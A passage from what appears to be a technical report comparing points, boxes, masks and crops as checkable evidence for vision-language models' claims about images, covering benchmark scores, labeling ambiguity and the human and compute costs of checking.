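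The original GroundAnything avoids most of the loss. If its points failed as often as the centers of PinGround's boxes, it would score about 72 on COCO and 74 on RefCOCOg, but it scores 85 and 89. The 13- and 15-point differences reflect its skill at choosing a spot on the object, which box scores don't measure.

Weaker models show a different kind of gap between boxes and points. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Dense200, Qwen3.7-Max scored 40.4 with boxes at the loose threshold and 66.3 with points. The metric can explain only a little of that difference, because when Li and colleagues used the centers of a smaller Qwen model's boxes as points on the same dataset, its score rose only from 44.0 to 51.9.

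The rest probably comes from having to write long lists. A crowded image may need a hundred boxes, and each box takes four numbers, while a point takes two. Li and colleagues found that the released Qwen3-VL-4B often kept repeating a box or shifting it slightly until it reached its length limit. This happened on an average of 16% of samples per dataset. If Qwen3.7-Max has the same problem, its points would be more complete evidence than its boxes in a crowded scene, even though boxes give more information about each object. GPT-6 Astra, with 86.8 and 86.6, doesn't seem to have this problem.

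A low score in one format can also mean that the researchers' prompt didn't suit the model. Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model, scored 76.0 for boxes on COCO and 30.7 for points. Yu and colleagues marked the points score as unreliable because they weren't sure they had prompted the model for points correctly. A model that returned good points in an unexpected coordinate format would get a similar score.

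### Masks

The main test of masks from short phrases is SA-Co/Gold, which Meta released with SAM 3 in late 2025. People score 72.8 on it, SAM 3 scores 54.1 and Gemini 2.5 scores 13.0. These scores aren't comparable to the F1 scores above, because each is the product, described earlier, of an F1 for masks and a score for recognizing whether the object is present.

If SAM 3 recognized absent objects as well as people do but outlined objects no better than it does now, it would score about 62. If it outlined objects as well as people do but recognized absence no better than now, it would score about 63. So around half of its shortfall comes from being worse than people at recognizing when an object is absent.

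The same caution applies to Gemini's 13.0. A model that draws reasonable masks but also draws them for absent objects would score low too, so the score doesn't mean that only 13% of Gemini's masks are good. It is evidence that a general model of 2025 was a poor source of masks compared with a dedicated one. Gemini 2.5 is now an old model, so its score is little evidence of how well Gemini 4 performs.

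The tests that Ai2 published with Molmo 3 in December 2026 give a hint of how accurately Gemini 4 localizes. According to Enter.co's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6 en visión 3D*, Gemini 4 Argon beat Molmo 3 on some tests of outlining objects in a photograph. It may have returned polygons, since Google's guides list pixel masks as unsupported in Gemini 4. This result is somewhat more believable than the ones Molmo 3 won, because a developer has little reason to publish tests that its own model loses.

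Those wins were mostly in three-dimensional tasks. Enter.co reports that the larger Molmo 3 estimated distances within the allowed margin 76% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were below 60%. Molmo 3 also led by about 18 points at judging which way surfaces face. An overseer can't use either result to judge whether a box around a mug is in the right place. Gemini also won one test of matching points between images, although Molmo 3 led clearly on the test described earlier, which includes whether a point is visible. So the choice of test can decide which model looks better, and the developer of one of these models chose the tests.

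### Measuring the model you have

Yu and colleagues' tables include GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. An overseer who relies on one of those three models shouldn't infer from similar scores on other benchmarks that it localizes as well as GPT-6 Astra. The largest models in the tables all have loose box scores between 76 and 81 on COCO, but their scores on Dense200 range from 40 to 87.

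A small private test would be more informative than another leaderboard. With 200 marks on images like those the overseer will see, a measured accuracy of 80% is reliable to within about 6 percentage points. That margin is too wide to rank two good models, but the test would easily reveal that a model's boxes fail in crowded scenes.

The overseer can also score every format by the same rule, which is whether the patch that the tool would cut out for a checker shows the object well enough to identify it. This rule would replace IoU. If the tool adds a 50-pixel margin to every box and mask, and cuts a 200-by-200-pixel square around every point, the whole red mug appears in all three patches from the model that placed everything 35 pixels too far left. The error that scored 1, 0 and about 0.5 at the start now gets the same score in every format. For a claim about the mug's exact edge, the overseer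 would still need IoU or a boundary score.

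## Which objects make a point, box or mask ambiguous?

Every score described so far relies on an object having one true region. But for many objects, two careful people would mark different pixels and both be right. An overseer who doesn't allow for this may reject good evidence, or accept a mark that shows something other than what the claim is about.

### The words, the region and the rule

Sometimes the words are ambiguous. "The mug is white" could refer to either mug in the kitchen photograph, but it is true of only one. Carion and colleagues list other ways a phrase can be unclear. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, people disagree about what counts as "large", and "brand identity" may not match any part of an image.

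A region can also be ambiguous when the words are clear. If a model marks the red mug with a mask that leaves out the handle, the overseer can't tell whether the mask was meant to cover only the body of the mug or is a poor mask of the whole mug.

People can agree on the object and still disagree about where it ends. Carion and colleagues give the example of a mirror, which may or may not include its frame. Someone has to choose a labeling rule for such cases. For a mug, they might have to decide whether to include the coffee inside it.

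When two marks for the same claim differ, their overlap hints at the cause. Boxes around two separate mugs don't overlap. A mask of the red mug's handle lies inside the mask of the mug, but their IoU is only 0.09. If a mirror is 200 by 300 pixels and its frame adds 20 pixels on every side, the masks with and without the frame have an IoU of 0.74. Marks on different mugs are the most serious problem, because the claim may be true of one mug and false of the other. Including the frame rarely matters unless the claim is about the frame or the mirror's size.

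### Partly hidden objects

A mask of a partly hidden object can cover only the visible pixels (a modal mask) or the whole object, including the hidden parts that someone has to infer (an amodal mask).

The largest visible piece of the mug behind the kettle runs from 620 to 680 pixels across, and part of the mug's handle shows through the kettle's handle. If the mug's handle ends at 720 pixels, a box around all the visible parts is 100 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.6 with the box around the largest piece. The inferred whole has almost the same box as the visible parts, because there are visible parts at both ends. The masks differ much more, because the modal mask has separate pieces and the amodal mask joins them across the kettle. A program that assumes a mask in two pieces covers two objects would therefore reject a correct modal mask of this mug.

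If the mug's handle were hidden, the model would have to guess how far the mug extends. Li and Malik (2016), in *Amodal Instance Segmentation*, note that many hidden shapes can fit the same visible part, especially when an object has movable parts and is mostly covered. But people tend to make similar guesses. *Semantic Amodal Segmentation* (2015) used a version of F1 to compare the regions that different annotators drew in the same image. The median score was 0.756 for visible parts and 0.723 for whole objects, while an earlier set of annotations of visible regions scored 0.425. The newer annotators had more focused instructions to label only meaningful regions and include every foreground object. Clear instructions probably affected agreement much more than having to guess at hidden parts did.

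Annotators can agree about what is behind a kettle and still be wrong. In *Amodal Ground Truth and Completion in the Wild*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) consider hand-drawn amodal masks subjective, so they worked out the true extent of objects from three-dimensional data, which an overseer with a single photograph can't do.

Still, an overseer who asks for both the modal and amodal masks can check them against each other. Li and Malik note that comparing them shows which object is in front. Any pixel in the amodal mask but not the modal one should belong to something that hides the mug. If some of those pixels show bare counter, at least one of the masks is wrong, because nothing there could hide the mug.

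A point avoids most of this problem if it lies on a visible part. For a hidden target, a model can give a label instead, as Molmo 3 did when it returned "not visible" for the gray cat in the demonstration that 智东西 describes. That label gives a checker no location to inspect and doesn't distinguish a cat behind the furniture from a cat outside the frame. An answer such as "hidden by the cat tree", with a box around the cat tree, would be easier to test.

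### Milk and smoke

Spilled milk has no natural units. If a large puddle has two small splashes beside it, a model could reasonably draw one box or three, so a claim that there are three spills is hard to check in any format. A single mask can cover all the milk without dividing it up. SAM 3 can produce such a mask because it predicts whether each pixel matches the prompted phrase, in addition to masking separate instances.

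Smoke has no clear edge either. It thins out gradually, so a yes-or-no mask needs a cutoff. Suppose a round puff of smoke completely hides the wall behind it at its center, and the share it hides falls linearly to zero 200 pixels away. If the mask covers only the area where smoke hides at least half of the wall, its radius is 100 pixels. If the cutoff is a tenth, the radius is 180 pixels. The IoU of these two masks is only 0.31, although each follows its own rule correctly.

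A point in the thickest part of the smoke is enough for a claim that there is smoke in the kitchen. But a tight crop around that point could look like a plain gray patch, so the checker also needs a crop wide enough to show where the smoke fades.

Claims about extent need a mask, and two masks are better when the edge is unclear, as with milk on a counter. The model could draw one mask around the pixels that definitely show milk and a larger one that also includes those that might. Suppose the smaller mask covers 70,000 of the counter's 320,000 pixels and the larger one covers 90,000. The milk then covers between 22% and 28% of the counter, which supports a claim that it covers about a quarter, but not that it covers more than a quarter.

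### Thin things

A cable has a clear edge, but very little area. Suppose one that is 5 pixels wide runs along the diagonal of a square 600 pixels on each side. For a cable of width w and a square of side L, the fill ratio is approximately

$$\text{fill ratio}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2}\,w}{L}=\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 5}{600}=0.012$$

The box covers 45% of the kitchen photograph, but only 1.2% of the box is cable. A checker who receives a crop of this box still has to search for the cable. If a tool shrinks the crop to 200 by 200 pixels, the cable will be less than 2 pixels wide. If the same cable ran straight across the photograph, it would fill its box.

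A mask leaves out the background, but shifting it sideways by half the cable's width, or 2.5 pixels, lowers its IoU to 0.33. The same shift leaves the box's IoU at about 0.99. A person would probably still accept the shifted mask, because it lies along the cable and the error is hard to see.

A mask of a thin object can also have a high IoU while supporting a false claim. Suppose the claim is that the cable runs unbroken from the kettle to the socket. If the cable has a 10-pixel break and the mask continues straight across it, the claim is false but the IoU is still about 0.99.

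A model could mark the cable with a series of points, but a checker who looked only at those points could miss a break between them. Ten boxes, each 60 pixels square, would cover the whole diagonal with a tenth of the single box's total area. Each would have a fill ratio of about 12%.

### Objects with a hole in the middle

When a box has a low fill ratio, its center often misses the object, as happened with many good boxes in the PinGround tests. The table compares some objects that could appear in the kitchen.

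| Object | Box in pixels | Fill ratio | Is the box's center on the object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | 100 by 120 | 80% | Yes |
| Cable lying straight across | 849 by 5 | 100% | Yes |
| Cable lying diagonally | 600 by 600 | 1.2% | Only if it hardly sags |
| Ring with a band 10 pixels wide | 100 by 100 | 28% | No |

An open pair of scissors can have the same problem as the ring, because the center of its box may fall between the blades. Starting from a mask doesn't necessarily help, because the average position of a ring's pixels is also in the middle of the hole. A tool that needs a point should choose the pixel in the mask that is farthest from the mask's edge, which for this ring is about 5 pixels inside the band.

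Whether a point correctly marks an object also depends on the labeling rule. Someone pointing out a ring on a table may well point at the hole, and most people would understand. But a recognizer that names whatever is at that exact pixel would report the table.

### One bunch or 20 grapes

If an image shows a bunch of grapes with 20 grapes visible, a model asked to mark "the grapes" could reasonably draw one box around the bunch or a box around each grape. If the reference uses the other option, the model's F1 under standard scoring is 0, because no single grape's box overlaps the bunch's box enough to count as a match.

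Carion and colleagues let the people who corrected SAM 3's training masks use a "group" mask for small objects that are hard to separate, which saves a lot of work. But an overseer who assumes that each mask covers one object would count a bunch of grapes as one grape, so each mask should be labeled as covering one object or a group.

A group mask can support a claim about the bunch as a whole. If all 20 grapes look about the same size, the 14 purple ones should take up around 70% of the mask. A program could then reject a claim that the grapes are mostly green by counting colored pixels, without separating the individual grapes. A claim about the number of grapes needs a point, box or mask for each one. Even 20 correct points show only that 20 grapes are visible, since other grapes may be hidden behind those.

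A single point is the most ambiguous mark for a plural claim, because the same pixel belongs to a grape and to the bunch.

### Letting more than one answer count

Dataset builders can reduce ambiguity by choosing a short list of categories and defining each one carefully. SAM 3 accepts any simple noun phrase, so its developers couldn't do that. They let annotators reject phrases that were too vague, and they built a part of the model to handle ambiguity. For the test set SA-Co/Gold, they also had three experts annotate each phrase separately. The scoring program compares a model's answer with all three annotations and keeps the best score.

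The mirror example shows a possible reason for keeping the best score instead of the average. Suppose two experts include the mirror's frame and one leaves it out. The table gives the IoU for three possible masks.

| Model's mask | Best of the three | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror with its frame | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Mirror without its frame | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Mirror with half the width of its frame | 0.86 | 0.86 |

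Averaging the scores would rank the mask that cuts through the middle of the frame above one that an expert drew. Keeping the best score gives both sensible answers the full score.

Taking the best of three scores is a generous standard because an answer can also match one expert's mistake. It helps only if at least one expert's interpretation of the phrase fits the model's output. SA-Co/Silver, a larger companion set, has just one annotation per phrase, so a reasonable answer may count as wrong. SAM 3 scores 54.1 on Gold and 49.6 on Silver. The different scoring may explain part of that gap, but the two sets also contain different kinds of images.

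### When the reference is wrong

A low score can result from bad labels as well as from ambiguity. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (2024) identifies three common errors in RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. Some descriptions fit several objects, some boxes are inaccurate, and some descriptions don't match the object the dataset gives as the answer.

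The way people collected the descriptions may have let some of these errors through. According to the survey *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020), one group of workers wrote the descriptions for RefCOCOg, and another group read each one and clicked on the object they thought it described. A description entered the dataset if the click landed on the right object, and otherwise someone wrote a new one. If an image showed two mugs, a worker who read "the mug" and guessed at random would click the intended one half the time, so half of such descriptions would pass. A click also can't show whether the box around the mug is accurate.

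People writing descriptions for RefCOCO+ weren't allowed to use words for location, which rules out "the mug on the left". Descriptions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ average only about 3.5 words, which leaves little room to tell similar objects apart. Those in RefCOCOg average 8.4 words.

*InstanceBench* (2026) describes a more careful audit of 300 descriptions from 150 images. Two annotators who had never seen the images worked separately. For each description, they saw every object of the same class, labeled in random order, but weren't told which one was intended. They chose the object they thought the description meant and judged whether it fit only that object. The second judgment can reveal descriptions that an annotator matched to the right object by luck. A third person settled disagreements. The annotators agreed 91.7% of the time on what type of reasoning a description required, but that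 figure doesn't measure how often they chose the same object.

Label errors matter more as models improve. Xiaomi-Lens-0, a model with 4 billion parameters, averages 92.9% on the RefCOCO family at an IoU of 0.5, according to 站长之家's *小米开源40亿参数多模态模型Xiaomi-Lens-0*. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the model never matched a wrong label, those labels would account for about 70% of its apparent mistakes. *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) treats mismatched labels as part of what limits any model's score. To find out how often such a model marks the wrong object, an overseer should look through a sample of its failures instead of subtracting its score from 100%.

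### How much agreement to expect

Disagreement between people limits how well a checker can score, even if the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose 80% of people include a mirror's frame and 20% leave it out. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time:

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$$

A checker that always includes the frame will agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. No checker can do better without knowing who drew the label. So if an overseer tests a checker on such cases and finds 80% agreement, that may be the best possible result.

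If a mask is compared with three people's masks and any match is accepted, a mask with the frame would match at least one of them 99% of the time. A mask without the frame, which is a less common but equally legitimate reading, would match only 49% of the time.

The human scores in *BEAR* give a rough idea of what to expect in easier cases. Volunteers' boxes had an average IoU of 0.83 for ordinary objects, 0.82 for parts of objects and 0.77 for objects described by their position. Their points succeeded 93.5% of the time for parts and 92.0% for objects described by their position. These figures come from five volunteers and 40 examples of each task, so the small difference between the success rates could be due to chance. Qi and colleagues also filtered out ambiguous content, so people would probably agree less on unfiltered photographs.

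A checker that draws its own box and rejects any box whose IoU with it is below 0.85 will probably reject many boxes that a careful person would draw. The overseer should set the threshold based on how closely people's boxes agree for the same kind of object, since a reasonable threshold for mugs could be impossible to meet for cables or smoke. It makes sense to be stricter about which object the mark is on, because people rarely disagree about that when the description is clear, and a mark on the wrong object can make a false claim look true.

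### Making the mark less ambiguous

Adding a box to a point helps tell a part from the whole, and it also helps with objects like a ring on a table. The box gives the ring's extent, and the point shows which pixels are ring rather than table.

Naming the part helps when the claim is about a part. A model that claims the handle is chipped should mark "the red mug's handle", not "the red mug". Carion and colleagues similarly warn that someone who asks SAM 3 for "fish" can't narrow the request by giving a tail as an example, because the examples have to match the phrase. The user has to change the phrase.

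Points labeled as inside or outside can define an object's edge without a full mask. A model that leaves out a mirror's frame could put an "inside" point on the glass and an "outside" point on the frame. A checker would then know that the frame was left out on purpose. RefLM's yes-or-no labels could also show this if one of its evenly spaced points fell on the frame.

An example can convey a rule that is hard to put into words. On COCO photographs that contained the requested object, SAM 3's average precision, a score that reflects both precision and recall, was 58.8 with only the object's name, 76.8 with only one correct box as an example, and 78.1 with both. Part of the gain from the box was automatic, because the box was one of the right answers. An overseer who uses examples to teach a rule should therefore take them from other photographs, if the model accepts several images.

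The most general fix is to state the labeling rule in the request. For the mug behind the kettle, the rule could be "mark visible parts only, include the handle, leave out the contents". The overseer should write the rule before the model marks anything. If the model can choose the rule afterward, it can justify a mask that misses the handle by defining the target as only the body of the mug.

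## What does it cost a person or a tool to check each format?

Outlining the red mug in the kitchen photograph by hand takes about a minute, because someone has to find it and trace its edge. Checking a finished outline only requires looking at it. Most published timings come from people who labeled images to train vision models, and many of those timings are for making marks rather than checking them. An overseer who assumes that checking a box takes as long as drawing one could overestimate the checking time several times over.

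### Seconds per mark

The table gives ranges from several studies, which used different images and different standards.

| Format | Time to make the mark | Time to check a finished mark |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 2.4 seconds for the first object, 0.9 for each further one | 0.8 to 1.1 seconds |
| Box | 7 to 25.5 seconds | 1.6 to 9.0 seconds |
| Mask | 54 to 79 seconds | None of these studies timed it |

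The times for placing points come from *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015), which had crowd workers click on objects in everyday photographs. *From colouring-in to pointillism* (Benenson and Ferrari, 2022) timed people checking points. Software chose each point, and a person pressed "yes", "no" or "unsure" to answer a question such as whether the point was on a pumpkin. Answers took 0.8 seconds on average for one set of images and 1.1 seconds for a more varied set. In the first set, 95% of the answers agreed with the reference labels.

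Someone who can see the image saves little time by checking a model's points, because judging a point takes about as long as clicking on the object. Checking may be more accurate, though. When Bearman and colleagues asked workers to click on every instance, 14.8% of the clicks landed on the wrong kind of object according to the reference labels, although some of those clicks were on real objects that the labels had missed.

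A mark mainly saves the time a person would spend searching for the object. In Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), *Training object class detectors with click supervision*, people took 1.87 seconds to click on the center of an object, while just labeling an image with what it contains takes about 1.5 seconds. Finding the object therefore takes most of the time. Those images were only about 500 by 300 pixels, and a mark should save much more time in a large, cluttered photograph or a long series of screenshots.

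A 2012 study by Su and colleagues is the usual reference for how long boxes take to draw and check. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2017) reports that study's median times as 25.5 seconds to draw a box, 9.0 to check it and 7.8 to check whether the image contained another object of the same kind. The 2017 paper's method cut the drawing time to 7 seconds by having people click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points.

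Checking a box can also be much faster than 9 seconds. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, asked five people whether boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. A yes-or-no answer took 1.6 seconds on average, and 2.2 seconds for boxes close to the threshold. Saying what was wrong with a box, such as that it covered only part of the object, took 2.4 seconds. In *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), a stricter check with a threshold of 0.7 took 3.5 seconds. Annotators took 2.6 seconds to confirm a relation between two boxed objects, such as a woman holding a tennis ball.

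In the 2016 experiment, 14.8% of "yes" answers and 8.5% of "no" answers in these quick checks were wrong, though most mistakes were on borderline boxes. Nearly half of all errors involved objects that covered less than a tenth of the image. The red mug's box covers 1.5% of the kitchen photograph, so a checker would probably do better with a magnified crop.

Training makes people much better at checking boxes. At first, the *Open Images* annotators accepted 15% of boxes that barely overlapped the object. After three rounds of practice with feedback, they accepted fewer than 4% of boxes with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.6, and 98% of those with an IoU between 0.8 and 0.9.

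An overseer should expect slower checks than these, because annotators usually worked through many images of one kind of object in a row and didn't have to read a new claim each time. Checking claims about a kitchen, then a chart, then a phone screen would take longer, even if the marks were equally clear.

### How long SAM 3's annotators took

Carion and colleagues timed the longer job of producing a complete set of correct masks for a phrase. They used detailed food and drink terms that neither SAM 3 nor its AI verifiers had been trained on. The table gives seconds per phrase.

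| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make all the masks | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| People start from SAM 3's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check the masks, check for missing objects, then make corrections | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI verifiers do both checks, then people make corrections | 152 | 6 | 23 |

The averages are close to the times for absent objects because 88.5% of the phrases in SAM 3's main training set describe something that isn't in the image. For the first and last rows:

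$$0.115\times236+0.885\times71\approx90$$

$$0.115\times152+0.885\times6\approx23$$

All of these times include adding, removing and redrawing masks as well as checking them. The times for absent objects are long partly because annotators had to look up unfamiliar foods, so confirming that a kitchen has no blue mug should take much less than 30 seconds.

Giving people SAM 3's masks to start from saved only 4 seconds on average. Splitting the work into separate checks saved far more, but only when the object was absent. When it was present, people still had to fix the masks, and the time hardly changed.

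The benefit of AI verifiers also depends on how many phrases describe absent objects. With the actual mix of phrases, the last method is almost four times as fast as making all the masks by hand. If only half the phrases described absent objects, it would be about twice as fast, averaging 79 seconds instead of 154. An overseer whose model mostly reports objects that are present would probably save less time than the headline figures suggest.

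The faster method's mask checks don't seem to have been less accurate. Carion and colleagues compared individual verdicts with the majority verdict of other annotators. The AI verifier for masks agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a human annotator.

In video, giving people masks to check made them slower. For phrases that described something in the video, annotators took 2,307 seconds starting from scratch and 3,221 seconds checking and correcting proposed masks. They also marked 9% more objects with the proposed masks, so at least some of the extra time went into finding objects they would otherwise have missed.

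### What the model spends

A language model usually produces its answer one token at a time, so longer evidence takes longer to write. Clark and colleagues count eight tokens for a point's coordinates in Molmo 2's text format, six for digits and two for spaces, whereas MolmoPoint needs three.

*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) reports a similar reduction in tokens for boxes. Its model, Rex-Omni, has a dedicated token for each coordinate value and used an average of 5.1 tokens per box on crowded photographs, compared with 74.5 for SEED1.5-VL, which writes coordinates as ordinary text. Four short numbers don't take that many tokens, so most of the difference must come from other text in SEED1.5-VL's answers.

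Even when each box is written compactly, a long list takes time to generate. Rex-Omni took less than 2 seconds to generate up to 29 boxes on one A100 graphics processor, but more than 16 seconds for over 400.

PinGround avoids most of this delay by querying many positions in parallel. Li and colleagues measured the time per image on an H100, a newer processor, for three models trained on the same examples with and without the method.

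| Model | Crowded photo, boxes in order | Crowded photo, PinGround | One described object, box in order | One described object, PinGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocateAnything | 6.61 s | 0.71 s | 0.23 s | 0.36 s |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.07 s | 2.04 s | 0.79 s | 1.73 s |
| GroundAnything | 19.07 s | 0.87 s | 0.72 s | 0.59 s |

For a single object, PinGround made two of the three models slower. On crowded photographs, it needed 1.6 to 3.7 times as many arithmetic operations because it also queries positions where there is nothing to find. It would help an overseer who is waiting for an answer, but it might not help one who pays for computing.

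Masks add little processing time if a model converts another format into them. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds on an H200 GPU to process an image with more than 100 objects.

### What a checking tool spends

When a tool checks a mark, the call to a recognizer uses the most resources, and the amount depends heavily on how much of the image the tool sends.

A recognizer that uses one image token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, as MolmoPoint does, and rounds up at the edges would need 64 tokens for the red mug's crop, which is 200 by 220 pixels including a 50-pixel margin. It would need 1,044 for the whole kitchen photograph. Sending the whole photograph with every question therefore uses about 16 times as many image tokens as sending a crop this size.

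If the recognizer needs the surroundings, the tool can have it process the photograph once and then run all its queries in parallel. PinGround already does this for the positions in its grid. Checking a mask takes somewhat more work because a second picture helps the recognizer. Carion and colleagues give their mask verifier a wide view with a box around the object and a close-up with the mask highlighted.

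Checking a point takes as much compute as checking a box if the tool cuts out a patch of the same size for each. Writing a point instead of a box saves the model a few tokens, which is negligible next to the 64 the recognizer needs to process the patch.

### Do people check more when it is easy?

Evidence that is easy to check helps only if people look at it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 731 participants. People had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The studies varied how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow and how much participants could earn. All three affected how often people accepted wrong advice.

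They conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. This could explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance, since people have little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as long as solving the original problem. Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow this easily.

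Marks on images should do well by that standard, because a person can judge a point in about a second. But unlike a correct path through a maze, which shows that the maze is solved, a correct point on a mug doesn't show whether the mug is chipped. Because the point is so easy to check, people might be satisfied before they look for the chip. The maze studies don't test for this, so an overseer should make sure that the quick check answers the question that matters.

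### Checking 20 mugs

Suppose a model claims that a café shelf holds 20 red mugs and marks each one. The invented photograph is 1,000 by 800 pixels, and each mug is the same size as the one in the kitchen. The table compares how long a person would take to mark all 20 mugs and to check the model's marks, assuming that the times per mark from the studies above apply here.

| Format | Tokens the model writes | Time to mark 20 by hand | Time to check 20 | Basis for the checking time |
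|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 60 | 20 s | 22 s | Measured: 1.1 s each |
| Box | About 100 | 140 s | 32 to 70 s | Measured: 1.6 s each for a loose check, 3.5 s for a strict one |
| Mask | About 100 | 1,580 s | 70 to 180 s | Assumed: 3.5 to 9 s each |
| Crop | About 100 | 140 s | 20 to 30 s | Assumed: 1 to 1.5 s each |

The token counts leave out point labels and assume that the model writes points as MolmoPoint does and boxes as Rex-Omni does. They also assume that a tool cuts the crops from the boxes and a converter turns the boxes into masks. The times for marking by hand assume 7 seconds per box and 79 seconds per mask.

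The checking time for masks is a guess, based on the range from a strict box check to the 9 seconds in Su and colleagues' study. The time for crops is how long people take to label the contents of a whole image. It would be longer if the checker had to name the object before seeing the claim, as they should. Benenson and Ferrari note that an earlier method, in which people typed a name for each point, was significantly slower than theirs.

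A tool would need to call a recognizer 20 times. If we also assume that each call takes as long as writing one box took in Li and colleagues' tests without PinGround, the calls would take 5 to 16 seconds when run one after another. With a 50-pixel margin around each mug, the crops would use 1,280 image tokens in total, slightly more than the whole photograph.

Suppose the model's answer has five faults. One mark is on a red bowl and one is on bare shelf. Two marks are on the same mug. Another mark covers only the left half of a mug, and one mug at the end of the shelf has no mark. The table shows which checks would catch each fault if the checker made no mistakes.

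| Fault | Points | Boxes | Masks | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on a red bowl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark on bare shelf | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two marks on one mug | Not if checked one at a time | Yes, by software | Yes, by software | Only with coordinates |
| Mark covers half a mug | Doesn't apply | Yes, if the check is strict | Yes | Yes, if the crop has no margin |
| Mug with no mark | No | No | No | No |

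The easiest checks catch the marks on the bowl and the bare shelf, which are the most likely to make someone believe in a mug that isn't there. Software can find the duplicate with almost no computation by measuring how much the boxes or masks overlap. It can't do that with points, because two points 40 pixels apart could be on one mug or on two. The half-covered mug is borderline for a loose box check because its box has an IoU of exactly 0.5, and people are slowest and least consistent near the threshold.

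Checkers make mistakes. If a person judges each point correctly 95% of the time, whether or not it is on a mug, they have about a 90% chance of catching both the point on the bowl and the one on the bare shelf. They would also wrongly reject about one of the 18 good points. A second person could recheck the rejected points, usually about three, in about 3 more seconds. Having the second person check all 20 would double the checking time, but could also catch a bad point that the first person accepted.

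Someone has to look over the whole photograph to find the unmarked mug. This took a median of 7.8 seconds in Su and colleagues' study and would probably take longer on such a crowded shelf. The search takes about the same time for every format, and the overseer does it once per photograph instead of once per mark.

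## Which format suits which kind of claim?

"There are two red mugs to the left of the kettle" makes several claims about the kitchen photograph: that it shows mugs, that they are red, that there are two of them, and that they are to the left of the kettle. One claim can be false while others are true, and a mark that settles one may not help with another, so it makes sense to separate the claims before asking for evidence.

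### Existence and color

To verify the claim that there is a red mug on the counter, a checker needs only one point on the mug. A box also gives the tool an exact patch to cut out, which makes the mug easier to recognize, but a mask adds very little beyond that.

A point on a red mug doesn't show that the mug is on the counter. The mug could be outside the window, or visible only in a mirror. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a counting test built from 546 photographs with mirrors and glass. Its questions are divided into 651 groups, each about one kind of object in one photograph. In 475 of the groups, at least one object was visible only as a reflection or through glass. A crop wide enough to include the edge of the mirror would usually show that the mug is a reflection.

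To check the claim that the mug is red, the checker needs a crop of the whole mug, because a single point might lie on a red stripe. A mask would let a program measure how much of the mug is red. A white mug under a red lamp would pass both checks, but a wider crop helps because a white wall under the same lamp would also look red. Mundra and colleagues' tests on crowded scenes showed that finding the right object doesn't guarantee the right color.

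### Reading text

A point or box can show where the writing on a mug is, but someone still has to read it. A claim about what the writing says needs at least a crop that contains all of the text at a legible size. If the mug reads "not dishwasher safe", an unaltered crop that begins after "not" supports the opposite claim, so the tool should leave a margin around the text, and the checker should look for blank space on every side. A second, wider crop can show what the text is written on.

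Models have a similar problem when software cuts a large image into pieces. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) show a bicycle whose brand name is split by a cut. They made neighboring pieces overlap, so one piece always contained the whole name. Overlap raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 75.7 to 76.9, although only some of those benchmarks involve reading.

Even a complete crop only establishes what the words are. A jar labeled "sugar" may contain salt.

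### Counting by pointing

A model that claims there are 20 red mugs on a shelf should give one point per mug. With only the number, an overseer has to count the mugs again. With points, they can check the total one mug at a time. If N is the number of marks and T the true number of objects, then

$$N=T+F+D-M$$

where F is the number of false marks, D the number of duplicates and M the number of missed objects. On the café shelf described earlier, two of the 20 marks weren't on mugs, one was a duplicate and one mug had no mark. The shelf therefore had 18 mugs, since 18 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 20. Checking the marks can reveal the false ones and the duplicate but not the missed mug, so it establishes only that there are at least 17.

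Errors can also cancel. If a model marks one bowl and misses one mug, its total is right but its evidence isn't.

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured all three kinds of error. They gave nine models a tool that draws numbered tags on an image, then compared the tags with the objects' known positions. The images were patterns of dots and photographs of 8 to 80 objects. The table shows errors per 100 real objects for four of the models.

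| Model | Missed objects | Duplicates | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 100.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22.1 objects and added 23.8 unwanted marks, so its total would be nearly right even though many of its marks were wrong. Some of these errors come from poor aim, since a mark that lands beside its object counts as both a false mark and a miss. Claude Sonnet 5's marks were much less precise than those of the Gemini models. The models that could point well rarely produced duplicates.

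Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's false marks fell from 21.6 to 6.1 per 100 objects when it placed one tag at a time and looked at each result before placing the next. This method also cost 12 to 15 times as much, and models tended to stop before tagging everything.

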